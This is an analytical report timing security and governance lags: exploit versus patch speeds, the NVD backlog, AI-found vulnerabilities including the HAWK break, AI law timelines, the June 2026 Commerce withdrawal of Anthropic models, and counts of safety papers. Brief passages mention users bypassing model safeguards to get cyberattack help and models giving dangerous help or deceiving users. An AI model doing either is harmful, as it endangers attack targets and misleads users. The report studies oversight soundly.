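Other companies that time the same race get very different results. VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, found an average of 120 days from publication to exploitation in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). The security company Rapid7 counts the days until CISA adds the flaw to KEV. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a mean of 28.5 days and a median of 5 for 2025.

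| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch released | First exploitation | Mean −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | CISA lists it in KEV | Mean 28.5 days, median 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Flaw published | Exploitation | Mean 120 days |

Software makers often publish a flaw and its patch together, so the three companies' figures probably differ more because they cover different flaws than because they use different start dates. The downward trend is more reliable than any single figure, since each company's latest figure is lower than its previous one. Anyone who quotes a single number of days for attackers' speed should name the company it came from.

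Even the publication dates are unreliable. Gooding (2026) reports in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* that MITRE plans to retire the responsible system in 2027. Errors in the start date affect a median of five days far more than they would affect OSHA's 93 months.

### How fast defenders repair

In its yearly report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon measures how long KEV flaws take to fix. It uses records from Qualys, whose scanners look for unpatched software on customers' machines. Qualys treats each copy of a flaw on each machine as a separate case and, after CISA lists the flaw, checks every week how many cases remain open. The weekly counts form a survival curve, like the one for unfinished rules.

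*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, looked likely to stay open indefinitely. Defenders had not slowed down, as the median time from detecting a case to closing it held steady at nine days. But the number of cases rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. By these percentages, defenders had closed about 216 million cases by day 28 in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. They closed 59% more cases in that window but fell behind because the total number of cases grew by 78%.

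The longer record looks better or worse depending on the measure. Over four years of data, the number of cases still open at day 28 rose from 31 million to 184 million. But the total number of cases grew even faster, from 68.7 million, so the share still open fell from about 45% to 35%. The share is more useful to a company deciding whether its own patching has improved, while the number is more useful to someone worried about how many targets attackers can find.

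Abbasi, who works for Qualys, concludes that companies cannot close the gap under current methods by adding staff or tools, and that they need automated repair, which Qualys promotes. Repairs rose 59% in one year, which is weak support for the idea that human-run patching has hit a fixed limit.

Other figures from Verizon's report look worse. Tenable, another security company, cites it as finding that organizations fixed only 26% of KEV flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the mean time to full resolution as 43 days, up from 32. These figures are compatible with Qualys's nine days if "full" resolution means fixing every copy in an organization, which isn't done until the most neglected machine is fixed.

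Neither the attack times nor the repair times come from a random sample. Mandiant dates attacks it tracks, and its dwell times come from targeted attacks it investigated. Qualys's data come from organizations that pay for a scanner, which probably patch better than those that don't. All these companies sell protection and have a commercial interest in alarming figures, although that doesn't make the figures wrong.

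### Subtracting one clock from the other

The period of exposure is the time during which attackers are using a flaw that a user has not yet fixed. If the patch comes out on day 0, attackers first use the flaw on day E, and the user installs the patch on day R, then:

exposure = R − E, or zero if R comes before E

Suppose a user always takes 43 days to patch. With Mandiant's 2018–19 average of 63 days, the user finishes 20 days before the attacks begin. At 32 days, the exposure is 11 days; at 5 days, it is 38; and at −7, it is 50. The user has not become any slower. In the last case, patching on the day of release would remove 43 days of exposure and leave seven that only the software's maker could have prevented. (These sums combine figures from different samples with different starting events, so they illustrate the method and do not estimate anyone's real exposure.)

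Averages can make such subtractions misleading. Suppose attackers first use a flaw on day 10, and four companies patch it on days 2, 4, 6 and 88. The mean patch date is day 25, which gives 15 days of exposure per company, but three companies have none and the fourth has 78 days. The median, day 5, correctly shows that the typical company patched in time, but it leaves out the one that attackers can still reach. The survival curve shows both that three-quarters of the companies patched before day 10 and that the rest stayed open until day 88.

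The curve also gives the correct average. If S(t) is the share of companies still unpatched on day t, then:

average exposure = the area under S(t) from day E onward

Here, that is 0.25 × 78, or 19.5 days per company. Most of the area is in the long tail, so getting the slowest companies to patch helps far more than speeding up the fast ones.

Medians are also useful on the attackers' side. In Rapid7's data, the mean time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing fell from 61 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025, while the median fell from 8.5 to 5. CISA therefore listed the typical exploited flaw three and a half days sooner, much less than the month suggested by the means.

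### The queue at the National Vulnerability Database

Government oversight has a clock in this race as well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts add details such as severity scores and affected products to CVE entries, so that security teams know what to fix first. The database is a rare case where outsiders can follow an overseer's capacity with simple bookkeeping:

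queue at year's end = queue at the start + new entries − entries processed

New entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). In 2025, NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that fewer than 50,000 flaws became public that year, so NIST processed the equivalent of more than four-fifths of a year's arrivals. But its backlog, which had been building since early 2024, kept growing. In April 2026, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

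That month NIST began giving priority to flaws that could do the most widespread damage and listing the rest without analyzing them unless someone asks. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. It also moved all waiting entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

The last change would immediately make the queue look much shorter, even though nobody had analyzed any more flaws. Anyone using a backlog to measure oversight therefore needs to know whether the overseer has changed what it counts as waiting. The share of new entries processed is harder to improve by relabeling. If NIST repeated its 2025 output in 2026, it would cover less than half of the year's entries. That might still be sensible, since attackers use very few flaws and NIST had always put the ones in KEV first. A fall in coverage means that capacity has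 fallen relative to demand, but how much it reduces protection depends on which entries NIST skips.

### AI-driven discovery in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in almost any software the company's researchers tried it on. Google figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) show that monthly disclosures of software flaws, by people and AI together, rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. By November 13, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double that of 2025.

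Google also counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited from January to August, up from 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to 18. Zero-days accounted for less than half of the increase, rising from 8 to 11 a month, and the rest came from flaws with patches already available. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosures. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software. A group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

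Still, attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, roughly the same share as the year before. VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of the year and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which matched its rate for all flaws. The largest AI bug-hunting programs only started in April and May, so the result may not last. The two companies' overall rates differ more than fivefold, which is another reason not to compare levels across sources.

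AI's share of discoveries is uncertain too. CVE entries have no standard tag for flaws found by AI. Cloud providers also often repair their own systems without requesting an entry, so the statistics omit some of the fastest repairs.

Attackers do seem to have become faster. In VulnCheck's data, the average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. AI probably explains little of the earlier fall in Mandiant's series, since Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches. Publication may also be becoming a poor starting point for measuring attackers' speed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, working from only a rough idea of what it concerned.

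There is no comparable figure yet for repair times in 2026, because Qualys's data end in 2025. The evidence for 2026 is mostly about workload. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June update, a record, and then 622 in July. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others, and Hendrix and Faler cite suggestions that rushed patches were to blame. If so, faster patching can do harm, much as faster drug review can. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, thinks the flood of patches may have peaked.

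### HAWK, withdrawn in a day

One flaw from 2026 seems to have had an almost instant response. HAWK was an experimental digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or file comes from its claimed sender. A team that included Leiden University researchers had designed it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a NIST competition for new standards, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

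Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29. The lag is one day if measured from publication and between four and eight weeks if measured from private notice. Only the longer figure includes the time the designers had to check the finding.

Withdrawal was quick mainly because nobody depended on HAWK. Its designers did not have to warn customers, replace installed copies or find a substitute first. NIST still had other candidates, and the competition exists to expose weaknesses before anyone adopts a design. The designers also had little reason to repair HAWK. According to The Hacker News (2026), they considered straightforward fixes, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, but concluded that these would make it uncompetitive. If banks and browsers had already been using HAWK, the announcement would only have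 started the response, and the survival curve would have taken years to fall.

Checking a discovery can take much longer than making it. In the same project, Mythos spent a week on an attack against a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Time to exploit and time to patch both leave out this delay, which will matter more as AI systems produce more findings for people to verify.

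### What carries over to AI models

Some of this already applies to AI. Google's researchers tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, including in the tools that connect models to other programs. Like other software flaws, these have makers, patches and dates. The same approach is harder to apply to the models' own behavior, such as giving dangerous help or deceiving a user.

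AI has no register of model flaws with CVE's standing. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the HAWK finding, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), has an AI-written summary and describes an event in which someone used Claude. A CVE entry instead identifies a defect in a product, so users can check whether they have it. Events can be timed too, but a list of events alone doesn't show how many defects remain open.

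Severity is also harder to agree on for AI failures than for software flaws. Software has a common scoring system, though Google uses its own risk ratings and NIST has largely stopped providing a second score. The harm from a model's failure depends heavily on who is using the model and what it can control. The same bad advice might be trivial in a chat but disastrous from an agent that runs a company's servers.

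The biggest difference between software and AI models is what counts as fixed. A scanner can check whether a machine has the patched version of a program, but retraining a model usually makes a failure rarer without ruling it out. If a model used to give dangerous help once in a hundred attempts and now does so once in a thousand, an attacker who can try ten thousand times will still almost certainly succeed. Researchers could define a fix as a failure rate below a chosen threshold on a given set of attacks, and measure how long it takes to reach it. They would have to reassess the fix whenever somebody found a new kind of attack.

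However, fixes for AI models can reach users faster than software patches do. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, so nobody keeps using an unpatched copy. But developers of open-weight models can only publish a safer version and cannot make anyone delete the old one, so the share of copies that are still vulnerable may never reach zero.

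## How far behind AI are its laws, by the same clocks?

The EU AI Act is a good law to time because it applies in dated stages. The European Commission proposed it on April 21, 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on August 2, 2025, and the power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates.

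### The EU AI Act from three starting points

Subtracting one date from another gives these lags, to the nearest month:

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal (April 2021) | Months since ChatGPT (November 2022) | Months since the first reasoning models (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2024 | 39 | 20 | −1 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 | 32 | 11 |
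| Enforcement powers | August 2026 | 63 | 44 | 23 |
| High-risk duties | December 2027 (scheduled) | 79 | 60 | 39 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2028 (scheduled) | 87 | 68 | 47 |

Counting from the proposal measures how long lawmakers took, which is how GAO timed OSHA's standards. But the 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators drafted the chapter on those models after ChatGPT became popular, so 32 months is a fairer figure for that chapter than the 51 months counted from the proposal.

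The law was already in force when the first reasoning models appeared, so it was early if we count from then. It didn't need rewriting to cover them because its strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on the computing power used in training, not on a list of products. For a model released today, the lag is zero because the duties and enforcement powers already exist. These dates don't show whether duties drafted with chatbots in mind suit AI agents.

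The lag is also ambiguous when counted in model generations instead of months. Between ChatGPT and the start of the duties, OpenAI released one new whole-numbered generation, GPT-4. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, so a deadline one week later would have raised the count to two. The original count rises to seven if it includes GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. In the following year, before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-5.6 and Anthropic from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.

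METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can complete, is a better unit because it doesn't depend on product names. It doubled a little less than twice a year, so in the 32 months between ChatGPT and the duties it doubled about five times, a roughly thirtyfold increase.

The measured delay also depends on whether the clock stops in 2025, when the duties began, or in 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce them. In the year between, the Commission's AI Office received information from developers and discussed compliance with them, and most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice, according to the European Commission. But it could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3%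 of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Someone interested in what companies do voluntarily might use the 2025 date, while someone interested in what the Commission can force them to do would use 2026.

The high-risk dates have already changed once and may change again. The act originally set August 2026 for the main high-risk duties and August 2027 for those covering AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. If new models keep taking the top of Epoch AI's index every 45 days, as they did in early 2026, about eleven will do so during the sixteen-month postponement.

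The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Anyone who relied on the original deadline would have calculated a lag of 63 months instead of 79. Until the duties apply, a Kaplan–Meier estimate should treat them as an open case, which had lasted 67 months by early December 2026.

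Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. The same institutions that took 39 months to bring the original act into force changed it in about eight months. The amendment was much narrower, and the approaching deadline gave them a reason to hurry.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, took effect on January 1, 2026, twelve months after state senator Scott Wiener introduced it. That count leaves out Wiener's stricter bill on the same subject, SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect 23 months after the introduction of SB 1047 and 37 months after the release of ChatGPT.

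The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December 2025, nine months after its introduction in March. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is 22 months after its introduction and 49 months after ChatGPT's release.

State laws may also face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to preempt or penalize burdensome state AI regulation, according to DWT (2025). If a court or Congress blocked one of these laws, its measured lag would stay the same, just as GAO's average still includes the OSHA standard that a court threw out.

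China acted faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI services on April 11, 2023, and the final rules took effect on August 15, 8.5 months after the release of ChatGPT and 5 months after that of GPT-4. The second lag is shorter only because GPT-4 came out later, so the difference isn't evidence that China was getting faster.

Chinese regulators also had earlier rules to build on. Five days before ChatGPT came out, they had completed rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-made text, images, audio and video. The rules took effect on January 10, 2023. If they count as the response to ChatGPT, China's lag was 41 days.

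Chinese regulators can issue such rules without a legislative vote, and they use them partly to control what chatbots say. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says China's government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. China's short lag is therefore weak evidence that it protects people sooner from the dangers SB 53 addresses.

### Two models withdrawn in a day

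Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier models, so by the measures above the US delay has not ended. Yet in June 2026 the US government got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn within a day. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

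Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and existing export regulations. Officials were reportedly worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. On June 26, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to DW. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, which was nineteen days after the directive.

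Officials could act so fast because Congress had given them the power nearly eight years earlier. Italy's data protection authority also used an existing law when it blocked ChatGPT about 120 days after its release. That law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation on privacy, had taken 76 months to go from proposal in January 2012 to application in May 2018. Time to act measures only how quickly officials use the powers they already have, not how long lawmakers took to create them, so it can be short even where lawmakers have passed nothing on AI.

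The EU also used an older law before its AI-specific ban took effect. In January 2026, after sexually explicit images appeared on X, the Commission opened an investigation into X's Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU's ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on December 2, at least ten months later.

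The American action was quick partly because officials skipped checks. The export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The directive also gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, said the bypass it reviewed had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. If that is right, withdrawing the models did little to protect anyone.

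Commerce's legal authority for the directive is also uncertain. Private letters imposing export controls are common in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence services, but no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person. Between 2009 and 2014, Commerce published three opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the directive, and if courts side with the customer, the government may not be able to issue one like it again.

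### Is the US framework a license?

On June 2, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers would let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, with the help of classified tests of their cyber abilities.

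A draft of the order set a review period of up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. At the pace of early 2026, two new models would reach the top of Epoch AI's index in 90 days.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and reports that agencies finished the framework in early August. The government arrangement therefore came about four months after the new capability, half the time China took after ChatGPT. But the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, so nobody outside the process can check what it requires. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit,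 is suing for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". After the government cut off Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the result involuntary preapproval.

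In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting any AI model oversight. Another article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. Both this article and the two think tanks could be right, because the article addresses what the law allows, while the think tanks describe what companies feel they have to do. The practical test is whether a developer could release a covered model without the government's approval and suffer no penalty. What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that companies had reason to doubt they could in June, but it doesn't show whether every later release needed approval.

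### Attempts to define governance lag

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is one attempt to turn governance lag into a standard indicator, in this case for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. Liu defines the lag as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to address its consequences.

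The definition has three parts. Observational lag is the time until the effects of deployment become reliably visible. For example, warehouse robots might take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack. Employment statistics would not show the change, because nobody would have lost a job. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the time until help reaches the affected workers or regions.

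Liu's most useful contribution is a rule for when to stop the clock. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By this rule, the June 12 directive counts, but the AI Act's 2021 proposal doesn't.

The rule leaves some hard cases. The Commission's investigation of Grok would stop the clock on the day it opened, though an investigation alone protects nobody. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would stop it in 2025 if "enforceable" means legally binding, but in 2026 if it means someone can impose a penalty. Liu also wants to report the share of deployments that regulators can see, since regulators may respond quickly to those and miss the rest. Liu notes that this share is hard to calculate today because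 no widely adopted public framework tracks these deployments quickly and precisely enough.

A 2026 post on an internet forum does give numbers for six advances in AI, including language models, self-driving cars and protein prediction, in four jurisdictions. It records when each advance became public, when a government first formally recognized it and when the first binding rule took effect. Recognition can come before the advance, as when the EU proposed its AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

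The median time from an advance to a binding rule was 10.2 months in China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months in the EU. The United States and Britain had no median because too many of their cases were still open at the end of 2025. But China's median rises to 31 months when milestones are combined, and a measure this sensitive to how events are grouped is not ready to serve as an indicator. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of advances suggests, since one law can supply the end date for several of them. And because the post found no agreed definition of adequate regulation, a weak rule that arrives quickly scores better than a strong one that arrives later.

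### When waiting is worthwhile

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025), an economic policy researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, disputes the idea that governments should hurry to close the gap. He borrows from finance the concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment. A company that can wait to see how demand develops before building a factory has a valuable option, which it gives up when it starts building. Likewise, a government that regulates now gives up the chance to write a better rule once it knows more. Rinehart adds that consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal governance documents already apply to AI.

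A simple calculation helps show when the argument holds. Suppose a technology has probability p of being dangerous, and a rule that would prevent the harm costs C. If the government waits a year and the technology is dangerous, the public suffers harm D during that year. The government has probability q of learning by the end of the year whether the technology is dangerous. If it doesn't find out, it adopts the rule anyway.

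Acting now costs C. Waiting has an expected harm of pD, but saves C if the year reveals that the technology is safe, which happens with probability q(1 − p). Waiting is therefore cheaper when:

pD < q(1 − p)C

With p = 0.2, C = 10 and certainty of getting the answer within a year, waiting is better as long as D is below 40. If the chance of getting the answer in that year is only one in four, waiting is better only if D is below 10.

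So the case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at the legal research group LawAI, has called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a prepared government response to be in place before the next major incident. Such measures raise q, so a modest early law can make it more sensible to wait before passing a stricter one.

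The calculation also assumes that the government can't recover the cost of an unnecessary rule. If it can change the rule cheaply, acting early gives up less flexibility. The EU did postpone its high-risk duties, but only six days before they were due to apply, when many companies had probably spent money preparing for them.

Waiting can also hurt businesses. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the Trump administration's case-by-case interventions, without clear rules, have created major uncertainty for the AI industry. Rinehart acknowledges that companies face this kind of harm, but thinks hasty state laws could leave everyone worse off. The June episode supports the claim that existing powers can fill gaps, but it also shows that companies may not learn how officials will use those powers until a directive arrives.

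Finally, an option to act later is worth little if acting later can't work. Rinehart argues that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention, but detecting a danger helps only if someone can still stop it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government may also lack the legal power to step in. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. For a dangerous open-weight model, D includes the harm during the year of waiting and much of the harm that follows, so waiting makes sense only if the chance of danger is very small.

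## What do counts of research papers show?

Research papers are another output of AI safety work, and there are enough of them to track from year to year. If the number of safety papers were growing more slowly than AI research as a whole, that would be some evidence that safety is falling behind. Published counts differ on whether this is happening. Researchers at Georgetown University put safety at about 2% of AI research. Stanford University reports a share near 8% that has been flat since 2019. In a tracker of the main machine-learning conferences, safety rose from 0.3% of papers to 8.3% over roughly the same years. Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a safety paper.

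### Georgetown's count of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project, searches a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew 312%, roughly fourfold, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

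ETO defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" once people are using them. The definition covers research on robustness (whether a system still works on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human intentions, but leaves out most work on privacy and public policy.

ETO trained a classifier to find safety articles among millions of articles, too many for people to read. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand from their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. On test articles, 73.1% of those the classifier marked as safety were safety articles, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles. If these rates held for the whole collection, about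 12,000 of the 45,000 articles marked as safety would be wrongly included, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 others. These errors partly offset each other, so the true total would be about 41,000.

The classifier's errors may not cancel out in practice. ETO drew some of its hand-labeled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common, but they are rare in AI research generally. If two in every 100 AI articles are about safety and the classifier wrongly marks one of the other 98 as a safety article, at least a third of the articles it marks are mistakes. A constant error rate wouldn't affect the growth figure, but some of the rules of thumb that ETO used to train the classifier were based on an article's publication year, which could have built part of the upward trend into the count.

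The 2% figure also doesn't show that safety's share rose, because it pools six years. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the first edition of the count, reported that safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022. AI research overall slightly more than doubled in the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share must therefore have nearly doubled, though ETO gave it as 2% in both editions.

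ETO has since extended its data to 2024. It counts 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with authors at American organizations, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. For AI research as a whole, it counts 459,932 articles from China, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research. Safety research grew faster than AI research overall in all nine countries for which ETO lists both rates. In the United States, safety research grew 66% and AI research 35%, while in China they grew 365% and 119%.

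Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, grew much faster, by 886% over the same period, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Of the ten countries that publish the most safety research, only India increased its safety output by more than that. So safety research has grown faster than AI research in general, but probably more slowly than research on the kind of model that worries people most.

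### Stanford's keyword search

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), counts only papers accepted by six conferences. Four of them (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) cover AI or machine learning in general, and two (AIES and FAccT) specialize in ethics and society. Stanford HAI searched these papers for keywords related to "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, explainability, and security and safety. It found 1,521 such papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024.

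Responsible AI made up 7.6% to 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, although at AAAI it fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025.

A flat share means that the number of responsible AI papers grew as fast as the total at these conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Stanford HAI warns in the same chapter that responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. That may be true, but the chapter's paper counts can't support the warning, because they compare responsible AI research only with other research.

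### The conference tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, introduces a tracker that covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes: AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misaligned behavior; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose slowly to 1.5% in 2023, jumped to 4.2% in 2024 and reached 8.3% in 2026.

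*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) also used language models to classify papers, 69,290 of them from ten conferences, and its results were almost the same. It found that safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The tracker has 0.7% and 6.1% for those years. This suggests that how a language model classifies individual papers doesn't affect the total much. It is weaker evidence that the definition is good, since Silva used a similar one and 59% of Silva's papers come from the tracker's three conferences.

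The number of safety papers in the tracker grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, more than a hundredfold, while their share grew only 25-fold. Both figures are correct, because the conferences themselves grew more than fourfold:

growth in share = growth in safety papers / growth in all papers = (999/9) / (11,979/2,701) = 111/4.4 ≈ 25

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. If NeurIPS accepts 5,286 papers, as many as Silva counted there in 2025, and 8.3% of them are about safety, the year's total of safety papers will be about 1,440. The number of safety papers would then have grown 160-fold instead of a hundredfold, but their share would still have grown 25-fold, so the share is the more reliable figure to quote. However, the 2019 share is based on only nine safety papers, and if the language model overlooked another nine that year, the true growth was half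 as large. Since 2020, when there were 26 safety papers, the share has risen about twelvefold.

### Two different figures near 8%

Stanford's 8% and the tracker's 8.3% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other. Stanford's figure includes papers on fairness, privacy and explainability. The tracker puts papers on fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate classes, which don't count toward its 8.3%.

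Removing the extra topics from Stanford's count makes the two more comparable, but it does not reconcile the trends:

| Papers accepted | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2,701 | 12,249 | 4.5-fold |
| Responsible AI at six conferences (Stanford HAI) | 329 | 1,521 | 4.6-fold |
| Security and safety at the same six (Stanford HAI) | 162 | 641 | 4.0-fold |
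| Safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (the tracker) | 9 | 744 | 83-fold |

The two counts of safety papers are fairly close for 2025, at 641 and 744, but for 2019 they are 162 and 9. The trends therefore differ mostly because of which 2019 papers each count includes as safety research.

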